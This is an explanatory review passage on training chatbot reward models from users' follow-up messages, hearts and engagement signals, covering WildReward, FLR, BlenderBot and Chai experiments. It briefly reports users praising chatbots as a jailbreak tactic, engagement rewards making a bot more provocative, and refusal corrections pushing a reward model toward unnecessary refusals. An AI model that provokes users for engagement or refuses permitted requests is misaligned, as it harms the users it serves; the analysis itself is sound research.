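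Without the checklist, GPT-4o often preferred replies written with no knowledge of what the user wanted. When given the checklist, it favoured the chosen reply in over 70% of the pairs it had written, but in only about half of those written by the smaller models. The researchers then used the verdicts made with the checklist to discard the smaller models' failed attempts.

This could mean that an ordinary judge overlooks what users care about. But the test is partly circular, because the summary used to write the chosen reply is also the checklist for judging it. If GPT-4o misread the complaint, it would write the wrong kind of reply and then judge it favorably.

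The researchers also had six people apply the checklists to 200 conversations. GPT-4o agreed with them 57.1% of the time (kappa 0.37), and they agreed with one another 63.3% of the time (kappa 0.44). GPT-4o therefore applied the checklists nearly as consistently as people did, but even people using the same checklist often disagreed. The comparison can't show whether the original users would have agreed with GPT-4o or with any of the six people.

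To measure what most users prefer, the researchers grouped similar requests and kept the 540 whose preferences were most typical of their group as the final test set. Without the checklist, LLaMA 3 trained on WildFeedback beat LLaMA 3 trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of comparisons and lost in 38.8%. With the checklist, it won 50.8%. The lead without the checklist is more convincing because the judge had no access to the summary.

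### What annotators found in whole conversations

To study how feedback develops over a conversation, Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, using Don-Yehiya and colleagues' categories. Two of them labelled about half of the conversations independently. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or none, and 0.60 on the exact category. A few messages fitted two categories, such as one that praised an answer and then asked the chatbot to continue from step 17.

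| User's message | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

These percentages don't apply to ordinary conversations. The LMSYS conversations were the ones in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. The 34 WildChat conversations were a random sample but unusually long, and 29 reached a fourth user message. The table is better evidence that feedback becomes more common as a conversation continues, although part of the rise may be because satisfied users leave early.

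Automatic detection did badly on these conversations. GPT-4o-mini found only 35.9% of the messages with feedback using Liu and colleagues' new prompt, which included worked examples, and 27.0% using Don-Yehiya and colleagues' prompt. The new prompt also raised more false alarms, with precision falling from 76.0% to 61.1%. GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy was 41.6%, so labelling every message as feedback would have been more accurate. Recall rose to 69.2% when it saw only a request, the reply and the next message, which suggests that long conversations are part of the difficulty. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current models may well do better.

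Praise was a poor guide to quality. Some LMSYS users praised chatbots for fulfilling inappropriate requests, and some seem to have used praise as a jailbreaking tactic to encourage the chatbot to go further. LMSYS prompts that led to praise scored 0.18 on a 0-to-1 measure of prompt quality, compared with 0.31 for random prompts. In WildChat, they scored slightly above average (0.33 compared with 0.31), perhaps because users there also praised good answers to demanding requests. The researchers didn't measure how much of the praise was for harmful replies.

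### Why the reported rates differ

The published rates of feedback in WildChat look incompatible:

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 10,000 follow-up messages | 18% of messages |
| Jin and colleagues | Follow-up messages | 36% of messages, or 45% with repeats and praise |
| Liu and colleagues | Follow-ups in 34 conversations | 92% of messages |
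| Shi and colleagues | 148,715 multi-turn conversations | Up to 13% of conversations |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | 1,000 multi-turn conversations | 49% of conversations |

Jin and colleagues found that 26.51% of user messages in multi-turn conversations were what they call re-attempts with feedback, in which the user refines the request or comments on the reply. That percentage is of all user messages, including the 27.07% that were initial requests, which open a conversation and so can't be feedback. Without the initial requests, re-attempts with feedback made up 36% of messages (26.51/72.93). Another 7% of these follow-ups repeated the request without adding anything, and 2% were positive.

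That is still twice the 18% that Peng and colleagues found (17% negative and 1% positive), mainly because the two teams defined feedback differently. Peng and colleagues told their classifier to use only strong, explicit evidence, and to label a follow-up question as neutral unless it clearly expressed approval or disapproval. Jin and colleagues counted any message that continued the same task with new guidance as feedback. In one of their examples, a user gets 20 themes for a summer camp and writes, "give me 20 more make them creative". The user may have found the first 20 dull, or may have liked them and wanted more. In another example, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in a fictional world, and then how different social classes there see it. Jin and colleagues count this as a re-attempt with feedback, but it looks like an ordinary next question. Peng and colleagues' classifier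 would probably label both messages neutral if it followed its instructions.

Jin and colleagues' classifier also had less context. Its input included the user's first request and the current one, but not the reply in between, so it couldn't check whether a message reacted to something in the reply. In a long conversation about one task, almost any message can look like another attempt at the first request. This may partly explain why Jin and colleagues classed 83% of user messages after the fifth turn as re-attempts with feedback.

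By a rough calculation, follow-up questions labelled neutral account for much of the gap. Peng and colleagues checked 200 of their classifier's labels and found that about 14% of the neutral messages were follow-up questions related to the previous reply. Since 82% of all follow-up messages were labelled neutral, these questions make up about 11% of the total. Adding them to the 18% gives roughly 29 or 30%, much closer to Jin and colleagues' 36%. The check was small, and the two teams used different releases of WildChat, so the figures needn't match exactly.

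Differences in sampling and conversation length explain much of why Liu and colleagues' figure is higher, at 92%. Almost half of the follow-ups in their WildChat sample were a user's fifth message or later, and Jin and colleagues also found that feedback dominates at that stage. Liu and colleagues' definition of feedback is broad too, and includes requests for clarification.

For whole conversations, the figures of 13% and 49% both come from imperfect detectors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' method probably finds too much. It flagged 454 of 1,000 LMSYS conversations, while the researcher who read such conversations found feedback in about 35%. Shi and colleagues' method finds too little. In a check on 50 conversations, GPT-4o's precision for dissatisfied messages was 83.3% but its recall was only 48.4%. The true number can be estimated as

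flagged messages × precision / recall.

GPT-4o flagged 27,711 messages as dissatisfied, which gives an estimate of about 47,700 dissatisfied messages (27,711 × 0.833 / 0.484). The human annotators' kappa for dissatisfaction was only 0.54, so this estimate is uncertain.

Peng and colleagues' 17% is the most useful of these figures for a developer who needs to identify bad replies, because it excludes users who merely asked for more. The higher rates are better estimates of how often users keep working on the same task.

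These figures come mainly from chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and newer products may differ. According to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's researchers found that positive follow-ups in ChatGPT were more than four times as common as negative ones by mid-2025, whereas in WildChat complaints far outnumber praise. Better models and different users could explain some of this reversal, but the classification is also doubtful. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that when OpenAI tested its classifiers, human annotators barely agreed on interaction quality, with a kappa of 0.13.

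### Where the labels go wrong

The largest gap in the data comes from users who leave without giving feedback. Jin and colleagues suggest that praise is rare because satisfied users often leave this way, and Shi and colleagues warn that their dataset may therefore reflect a dissatisfied minority. But frustrated users leave too, so silence is not a reliable sign of satisfaction. A developer could ask a language model whether the chatbot completed the task, but this is also unreliable. When Hicke and Tomlinson tried it on a sample with many doubtful cases, the model agreed with one annotator on 52% of conversations and with the other on 39%. They estimate that agreement on typical conversations would be 72% and 81%. The model's judgments mostly depended on whether the user had a concrete task that could be completed.

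A change of topic is almost as ambiguous as silence, because the user may have got what they needed or given up. In Peng and colleagues' check, about 86% of neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous reply. Some definitions count such messages as dissatisfaction, such as Shi and colleagues', which includes not responding to the chatbot's questions or suggestions. If a chatbot ends a good cover letter by offering to write a follow-up email, and the user asks about train times instead, a classifier could label the letter unsatisfactory.

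Users can also be wrong, and the methods detect dissatisfaction without checking whether the complaint is correct. Suppose a chatbot says that the capital of Australia is Canberra and the user insists that it is Sydney. The message fits the category of an error with a correction. WildFeedback's procedure would store the true answer as the rejected reply, and could prompt GPT-4o to write a new one that matches the user's mistaken belief. Shi and colleagues list unrealistic expectations as a sign of dissatisfaction, though in that case the user is at fault.

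A complaint can be partly mistaken and still be useful. One WildChat user asked for "a 2000 word essay" and then objected, "i said 2000 + word". The user had misquoted the request, but the reply was still too short, at about 9,400 characters, or roughly 1,500 words.

Complaints about justified refusals are a special case of users being wrong. If a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request and the user protests, the refusal gets labeled as a bad reply. Such cases are uncommon, as Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere. Even so, Peng and colleagues found that correcting just 572 such labels greatly changed how their reward model scored refusals. Shi and colleagues address the same problem with an instruction to write safe replies, which they acknowledge isn't foolproof.

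The last common error is to blame a reply for missing a requirement that the user added later. For example, a user may ask for a warmer cover letter only after reading the first one, and the user who asked for 20 more camp themes hadn't asked for creative ones the first time. A developer can reduce these errors by checking whether the complaint repeats a condition from earlier in the conversation. Even then, the complaint may be about a different reply. Liu and colleagues assumed that feedback always refers to the latest reply, but they acknowledge that users sometimes want to revise an earlier one.

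## How is a reward model trained on users' written replies?

Once a developer has labels for logged chatbot replies, they can train a reward model to predict labels for new replies. The developer uses the user's next message only to make the label and leaves that message out of the reward model's input, because the model will have to score replies that no user has responded to yet.

### An early attempt with BlenderBot

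Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, trained reward models on users' replies to BlenderBot, a social chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. They labelled 3.1 million of its replies good or bad by simple rules about the user's next message, such as whether there was one, whether it had at least 20 words, or whether it sounded joyful. For each rule, they trained a small classifier as the reward model, to predict the label from the conversation and the reply. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies at a time, and the classifier picked the one it scored as most likely to be good.

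Crowdworkers compared these replies with the ordinary BlenderBot's. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost. GPT-3.5-Turbo counted the controversial and unfriendly replies.

| Rule for a good reply | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user writes back | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
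| The user writes 5 words or more and sounds joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Rewarding BlenderBot whenever the user replied made it more provocative without improving its quality, perhaps because people reply when provoked. The 20-word rule produced the largest improvement in quality but also made the bot's replies unfriendly more often. Only the rule that accounted for the user's mood improved both quality and politeness.

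### How WildReward labels replies

To train the reward model WildReward on WildChat, Peng and colleagues used an LLM to interpret the user's next message, so a long complaint didn't count as a success. Before labelling, they kept only English and Chinese conversations. They dropped requests that needed images, web searches or an attached document, and conversations with more than 20 earlier turns. They also dropped requests of fewer than five words and chatbot replies of fewer than ten. This last rule removes some of the clearest complaints. A user who demands a one-word answer and gets a short sentence has good reason to object, but the exchange is excluded because the chatbot's sentence is too short.

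The LLM, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, then sorted the follow-up messages into five levels of satisfaction. The examples come from its instructions.

| Level | Example | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "This is wrong." | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++." | 2 |
| Neutral ambiguity | "Okay, next question." | Discarded |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | 3 |
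| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

Neutral was the default level and praise was scarce, so the researchers looked for more praise among the neutral messages. They reasoned that if a user praises one reply, the replies just before and after it on the same topic are probably good too. Suppose a user gets a cover letter and responds with a neutral message, "Now write a short email to send with it". If the user then responds to the email with "Thanks, now write a subject line for the email", the letter can also count as approved. The two messages must be within two turns of each other, and their embeddings must have a cosine similarity above 0.6.

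This search added about 12,310 positive examples. The researchers checked 20 cases, and 18 of them (90%) supported their reasoning. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

The researchers then used gpt-oss-120b to find complaints about justified refusals, and corrected about 572 labels. They discarded the remaining neutral messages, which left roughly 186,000 examples, each with a conversation history, a request, a reply and a label from 1 to 4. They checked 100 of these and found little noise.

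However, some labels reflect the LLM's own judgment of the chatbot's reply rather than the user's reaction. When a user's message is unclear, the instructions for the five levels let the LLM mark an excellent reply as positive engagement and a poor one as rejection, whatever the user wrote.

This probably happened often. The 12,310 added examples increased the number of positive examples by 29%, from about 42,000 to 55,000. The remaining 131,000 or so examples were negative, about three for each original positive. In the researchers' preliminary sample of 10,000 messages, by contrast, negative messages outnumbered positive ones by 17 to 1. The instructions for that sample also counted interested follow-up questions as positive but had no fallback, so the fallback is the most likely source of most of the extra positives. Much of WildReward's positive data may therefore record an LLM's opinion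 of the reply instead of the user's.

### Ordinal regression

WildReward's labels have an order, since 4 is better than 3 and 3 is better than 2, and ordinal regression is a way of training a model to respect that order. Instead of predicting the label directly, WildReward estimates three probabilities: that the label y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss for one example is

L = −Σ [ I(y > k) log P(y > k) + (1 − I(y > k)) log(1 − P(y > k)) ], summed over k = 1, 2, 3.

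I(y > k) is 1 if the label is above k and 0 if it isn't. The formula is the ordinary loss for a yes-or-no prediction, applied to three questions and added up. The reply's score is

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3).

Suppose the three probabilities for a reply are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.7. The same probabilities imply a 10% chance of label 1, 30% of label 2, 40% of label 3 and 20% of label 4, and the average label, weighted by those chances, is also 2.7.

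The loss is 0.84 if the true label is 3, 1.25 if it is 2, 2.23 if it is 4 and 3.44 if it is 1. Training therefore corrects the model most when it predicts a fairly good reception but the user flatly rejects the reply.

Peng and colleagues chose this loss partly because it doesn't assume that the levels are equally far apart. But the final score does treat them as equally spaced, since each step is worth one point. A reply that is certain to be corrected scores 2, and so does a reply that is equally likely to be rejected outright or to get an interested follow-up. Some developers would consider the second reply much riskier.

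Pang and colleagues' two-way classifier produced a probability, which BlenderBot used to rank 20 candidate replies. WildReward therefore goes too far in arguing that such classifiers can't rank replies and so can't serve as reward models. Its own reward model is in effect three such classifiers added together, and its advantage comes from finer labels and a more careful reading of users' messages.

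The score also describes only users who react. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* separates whether a user liked a reply from whether they acted on it, since both determine whether a signal such as copying the reply appears. WildReward leaves out most cases in which the user took no action. Suppose 800 of 1,000 replies satisfy their users but only 8 of those users say so, while 100 of the 200 dissatisfied users complain. Then 93% of the labelled replies are bad, though 80% of all replies were good. WildReward could still rank replies correctly if people complained equally readily about every kind of fault, but they complain more readily about some faults than others. A score of 2.7 therefore predicts the label a reply would get if it got one, not how satisfied the average user would be. The score also does not depend on who is asking, although some other methods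 add a description of the user.

### Results on standard benchmarks

The researchers trained two versions of WildReward, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen3 models and compared them with eight conventional reward models of up to 70 billion parameters. On most of the tests, the reward model has to pick the better of two replies. RM-Bench tests whether it can do so when the replies differ in style. In the hard version, the wrong reply has the more attractive style. PPE Human consists of real users' votes from Chatbot Arena, and PPE Correctness tests whether the reward model can find a right answer among several attempts.

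The comparison leaves out a stronger reward model of the same size, also based on Qwen3, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had already released in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They trained it with the Bradley–Terry formula on 26 million preference pairs, which they selected from public datasets using human annotators and LLMs. Its results are in the last column.

| Benchmark | WildReward-8B | Best of the eight | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) |
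|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 | 93.7 |
| RM-Bench Easy | 83.5 | 92.2 | – |
| RM-Bench Normal | 78.4 | 80.0 | – |
| RM-Bench Hard | 69.7 | 62.8 | – |
| RM-Bench, average of the three | 77.2 | 75.4 | 82.6 |
| PPE Human | 62.5 | 64.6 | 70.6 |
| PPE Correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 | 75.1 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 | 73.4 |

WildReward beat all eight older models by a wide margin on RM-Bench Hard and narrowly on PPE Correctness. It trailed the best older model on every other individual test, including by nine points on RewardBench. Skywork's model was well ahead of WildReward on every test that both papers report. Even Skywork's smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, did better than WildReward-8B on both PPE tests and on JudgeBench.

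Skywork used about 140 times as many examples, so this doesn't show that a curated pair is more useful than a user reaction. WildReward's results show that a reward model can learn a good deal from user messages without hand-labelled preference pairs, but they don't suggest that such a model is the best available.

WildReward's accuracy fell by 14 points between the easy and hard versions of RM-Bench, compared with 38 points for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the strongest of the older models on average. Peng and colleagues think WildReward's drop was smaller because real users complain about answers that are wordy and wrong. Another reason may also be that nearly all the replies in WildChat came from one company's chatbots, which write in similar styles, so style may not have helped much in predicting the labels.

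The weaker result on PPE Human is more surprising, since this is the only test made of real users' choices. But voting between two replies is a different kind of judgment from complaining about one. People comparing two replies can choose the longer or better-looking one even if they would have accepted either. A reward model that has learned to ignore style will predict some of those votes incorrectly.

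### The effect of 572 refusals

To find out how much the data cleaning mattered, the researchers retrained the 4B model without one or both of the extra steps. They tested the resulting models on RM-Bench Normal, whose safety questions include harmful requests, where the refusal is the right choice, and harmless ones, where the helpful answer is right.

| Training data | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Chat |
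|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 90.4 | 72.0 | 79.3 |
| Without the added positives | 68.3 | 77.5 | 77.3 |
| Without the refusal check | 28.5 | 97.0 | 80.0 |
| Without either | 39.7 | 95.5 | 77.0 |

Without the refusal check, the model scored a harmful answer above a justified refusal in more than 70% of cases. The corrected labels make up only 0.3% of the data, but refusals are rare in the logs, and users seldom thank the chatbot for them. Without the corrections, the model can therefore learn the simple rule that refusals are bad, and a few hundred corrections are enough to prevent this.

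The corrections also have a drawback, which Peng and colleagues don't discuss. Accuracy on harmless requests fell from 97.0 to 72.0, so the finished model scores an unnecessary refusal higher in 28% of those cases. A chatbot trained with it could become overcautious. The average of the two safety scores still rose from about 63 to 81, so the check was worthwhile overall, but it also shifted the balance of errors towards unnecessary refusals. Developers who use such data should therefore test both harmful and harmless requests.

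The smaller differences in the table are harder to interpret. Leaving out the refusal check slightly improved the chat score, and leaving out the added positives changed the refusal score by 22 points, although the added positives have no obvious connection to refusals. Repeated training runs would show how much of these differences is due to chance.

### Calibration

A reward model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it is 80% confident in each of 100 choices, about 80 should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the choices into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

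ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of choices in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model makes 60 choices with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and 40 choices with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. The ECE is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 0% = 6%.

WildReward gives each reply a score but no confidence, so Peng and colleagues used the gap between two replies' scores as a measure of confidence. They converted the gaps to percentages with a formula fitted on half of RM-Bench Normal, then measured the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half. WildReward's ECE was 2.76%, against 8.81% for ArmoRM, a conventional reward model from 2024. They give no other comparison, so the result can't show whether user feedback or ordinal regression was responsible for the lower error.

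Low calibration error also doesn't imply high accuracy. A model that guessed at random every time and reported 50% confidence would have a calibration error close to zero. Good calibration is useful because it helps developers tell which verdicts to trust. When the researchers kept only pairs with scores more than 0.2 apart, about half remained, and accuracy on them rose to 87%. Accuracy on the other half must then have been about 70%, and a developer could send those pairs to a stronger judge or a person.

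### Comparing replies to different requests

Bradley–Terry training compares only replies to the same context, so it doesn't make a poem's score comparable with the score of a piece of code. A developer who wants to flag every bad reply in a product needs scores that are comparable across requests. Peng and colleagues used ROC-AUC to test for this. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good reply scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For example, if three good replies score 3.1, 2.6 and 2.0 and two bad ones score 2.4 and 1.5, the good reply scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

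The test used 948 replies from WildChat conversations that the researchers had kept out of training, about half with positive feedback and half with negative. WildReward separated the two groups much better than the conventional reward models did.

The comparison favours WildReward, though, because the same pipeline labelled the test items and the training data. If gpt-oss-120b consistently misreads some kind of message, WildReward will have learned the same mistake and will be marked correct for repeating it. Two of the researchers checked the test items by hand, but they were looking for complaints that reflected personal taste rather than a poor reply, and they removed any that either of them flagged. That left complaints that other people would also consider justified, so the test provides little evidence about whether WildReward can predict an individual's satisfaction.

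WildReward could also score well on this test without judging the replies. Users probably complain more about some tasks, such as long essays or code that has to run, than about others. A model that learned which requests lead to complaints would get a good ROC-AUC, because the good and bad replies here answer different requests. That wouldn't help it choose between two replies to the same request, which is what pairwise benchmarks test, and WildReward's lead on those benchmarks was much less consistent.

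### More users, same amount of data

WildReward learns from thousands of people, whereas a paid annotation project may employ a few dozen. To test whether the number of people matters, Peng and colleagues built pairs of equal-sized training sets, one with ten times as many users as the other. Models trained on the sets with more users consistently did better on RM-Bench Normal. Larger training sets generally helped too.

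A developer with a limited labelling budget should therefore spread it across many users, taking only a few messages from each. The experiment doesn't show why this works. Ten times as many users bring more varied opinions but also more varied requests, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may ask for much the same thing each time.

### Training a chatbot with WildReward

The researchers then used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot from Meta, with DPO on 20,000 prompts. In the offline version, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt before training began, and the replies with the highest and lowest scores became a preference pair. In the online version, the chatbot wrote eight new replies to each prompt during training, so the pairs reflected its current behaviour. WildReward scored every reply in both versions, and no users took part.

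| Benchmark | Before training | Offline, WildReward | Online, ArmoRM | Online, WildReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.6 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500 | 49.6 | 48.6 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.0 | 48.5 | 50.3 | 48.9 |
| IFEval | 78.7 | 80.9 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 37.9 | 41.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.7 | 63.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 58.6 | 60.4 | 62.6 |

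The first two benchmarks test mathematics, MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and IFEval tests whether a chatbot follows instructions that a program can check. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard rely on an LLM judge.

Online training with WildReward gave the best result on every benchmark except MMLU-Pro. The biggest gains were on the two benchmarks scored by an LLM, GPT-4o mini. The researchers treat these benchmarks as stand-ins for human opinion, but the gains in mathematics and instruction-following are firmer evidence because they don't depend on an LLM's scoring.

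Offline training barely helped. Peng and colleagues suggest that as training went on, the fixed replies stopped resembling what the chatbot would write. The offline version also had four candidates per prompt instead of eight, so the best and worst replies were probably closer in quality. No offline run used eight, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the timing. The researchers didn't try full reinforcement learning with WildReward because of the computation required, so how well it resists heavier reward hacking is unknown.

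### Scoring a reply by the response it would get

Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, also started from the idea that people respond differently to good and bad replies, but their method needs no recorded conversations. They wrote lists of messages a satisfied or dissatisfied user might send, such as "That makes perfect sense!" and "You didn't adhere to my instructions." They then used a language model to compute how probable each message would be as the user's next one, given the conversation and the reply.

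They call the method Follow-up Likelihood as Reward, or FLR. The score is

s = average log P(positive message) − average log P(negative message).

If the positive messages have an average log probability of −18 after one reply and the negative messages average −21, the reply scores 3. Another reply with averages of −20 and −19 scores −1, so the first reply ranks higher. The researchers calculate this score separately for understanding, interest and following instructions, using ten positive and ten negative messages for each, and then average the three scores.

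FLR's accuracy depends on both halves of the formula. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the role of the user, FLR picked the preferred reply in 66.4% of pairs on average across eight datasets. Accuracy fell to 54.7% with only the positive messages and 57.5% with only the negative ones.

The idea is older than modern chatbots. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020) scored conversations by how likely a small language model was to continue them with particular responses, and *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood* (2022) simplified this by using a fixed list of responses. Both papers used their scores to evaluate dialogue systems, while Zhang and colleagues also used theirs for training.

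FLR avoids WildReward's problem with silent users because it can compute the probability of thanks and of complaints for every reply. But these probabilities come from a language model, not from what a product's users said, so FLR will miss any fault the model doesn't detect and any complaint the model wouldn't predict.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, FLR was less accurate than the best conventional reward model, ArmoRM, which averaged 76.3% on seven of the eight datasets (it had trained on the other). FLR's accuracy rose to 71.0% when the researchers trained the language model on 100,000 written critiques of replies, which GPT-3.5-Turbo had reworded to sound like users' messages. They considered using real follow-up messages but decided these would be too noisy and too expensive to clean.

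DPO with FLR scores raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.7% to 33.2% with the basic method and to 35.2% with the best version. DPO with ArmoRM's scores raised it to 41.4%. Qwen2-7B-Instruct got slightly worse when trained on its own FLR scores, falling from 29.7% to 28.8%. But WildReward outperformed ArmoRM in Peng and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different chatbots, prompts and judges, but together they suggest that real users' reactions contain information that a simulated user's reactions lack.

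### Using what the complaint says

A label from 1 to 4 records how unhappy a user was and discards the reason. "I asked for Python, not C++" becomes a 2, and so does a complaint about a missing paragraph. Kleine Buening and colleagues keep the message and do without a reward model. They run the same chatbot twice over a logged reply, once with the original context and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. For each token, they compute

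advantage = log P(token, knowing the next message) − log P(token, not knowing it).

If a user complains about an unwanted explanation, the chatbot assigns a lower probability to the words of that explanation after reading the complaint. A word whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1 has an advantage of about −1.6, and training makes it less likely. The words that answered the question stay as likely or become more likely. One complaint can therefore correct part of a reply, whereas a reward model would lower the score of the whole reply.

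Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 49.3% to 51.9%. Qwen3-4B improved more, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on a set of difficult prompts. Two other models gained less than two points on AlpacaEval 2. The method works only where a user has responded, and it doesn't produce an evaluator that could score other replies or compare chatbots.

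Keeping the whole message also keeps parts that shouldn't change a chatbot's general behaviour. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a language model split the user messages in 15,000 of WildReward's training examples into separate points. Qwen3-8B classified only 19% of the points as requirements that any good reply to the original request should have met, 43% as optional refinements, such as asking for an analogy, and 38% as giving no usable direction, for example because they were new requests. An LLM annotator judged that 50.4% of the tasks had feedback that was relevant, specific and clear enough to act on, compared with 97.0% in a dataset of simulated users, so simulated feedback is a poor guide to how much a developer can learn from real feedback.

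Li and colleagues trained their chatbots to meet the requirements by default and to apply refinements only where they seemed to fit. When they treated both as general rules, Mistral's Ministral3-14B had a win rate of 64.6% on AlpacaEval 2 instead of 66.4%. They also used WildReward-8B to judge some of their results. They left chatbots trained with WildReward out of the comparison because the same model would have been used both to train and to judge them.

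## What happens when reactions in a live product become the reward?

Chatbot products record what users write, and also when they tap a heart or a thumbs-up, ask for a different reply, close the app, or come back the next day. A company can count these reactions without using a language model to interpret them, and a popular product collects millions. But people react for many reasons besides the quality of a reply, and a chatbot trained to get more reactions will do more of whatever produces them.

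### An early test at Chai

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on the app's logs to predict whether a user would keep talking and whether they would press the button for a new reply. The chatbot, based on the open model GPT-J 6B, wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the user saw the one with the highest score.

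The researchers measured the effect with A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares what they do. The changes in the table are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model. Retention is the share of new users still active on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
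| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding longer conversations made them longer but did the least to bring users back. Some of the extra messages may have come from users still trying to get a decent reply. The paper's headline figures, conversations up to 70% longer and retention up by more than 30%, come from different experiments, so they don't show that the longer conversations caused the better retention.

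Star ratings were less useful, because 84% of them were the maximum of four stars. Most of the information was in the rare bad ratings. A reward model trained to predict three or more stars increased conversation length by about 10%, while one trained to predict four stars had no clear effect.

### Training a model to predict hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as one of several rewards for training a chatbot, a procedure they call RLUF. They chose hearts because a heart is clearly positive, Meta AI receives enough of them, and users who give them are more likely to return.

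Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart. A random sample of a million replies would contain about 1,000 with hearts, and a model that never predicted a heart would be right about 99.9% of the time. The researchers therefore built a training set of one million examples in which 10% of the replies had a heart. Each example contains up to ten turns of history, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. The reward model, P[Love], is a version of Llama 3 8B that outputs the probability that a reply will receive a heart.

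Raising the share of hearts also raises the probabilities that the model learns. The odds of a heart are its probability divided by the probability of no heart. In the product they are 0.001/0.999, and in the training set they are 0.1/0.9. The second figure is about 111 times the first:

(0.1 / 0.9) / (0.001 / 0.999) ≈ 111.

To turn an output into a real rate, a developer divides its odds by 111. An output of 0.5 has odds of 1, which become 1/111, or a probability of about 0.9%. An output of 0.9 becomes about 7.5%, and an output of 0.1 becomes 0.1%, the average rate.

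The correction never changes which of two replies scores higher, so it doesn't matter when a chatbot only has to pick its best candidate. But it can change which chatbot has the higher average. Suppose one chatbot's two replies both score 0.5 and another's score 0.9 and 0.05. The first has the higher average score, 0.5 against 0.475. By the corrected scores, though, the second would get about four times as many hearts, because its best reply is much more likely to receive one.

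A label of 0 is also weak evidence that a reply was bad, since nearly every good reply goes without a heart. The hearts are on replies to different messages, so P[Love] isn't trained on users' choices between two replies to the same message. Han and colleagues used Anthropic's public preference data to test how much this lack of comparisons matters. They kept one reply from each pair, labelled it good or bad, and trained a reward model on these single replies. Its accuracy at picking the preferred reply was only 3% lower than that of a model trained on the full pairs. That is encouraging, but every reply in that experiment had a deliberate label, whereas nobody reacted to 99.9% of Meta AI's replies.

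### Predicting how users will react to a new version

On 5,000 later conversations, P[Love] scored a reply with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time (a ROC-AUC of 0.85). Some of this accuracy may come from the context, since a user who has just written "thank you so much" is probably more likely to give a heart whatever the chatbot answers.

The more useful test compared whole versions of the chatbot. The researchers had ten versions answer the same 10,000 recorded prompts, a form of replay, and averaged each version's P[Love] scores. They then compared these averages with the change in the rate of heart reactions when real users tried each version in an A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the lower end is high. The distortion in the averages evidently did little harm to the comparison, whether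 or not the researchers corrected the scores.

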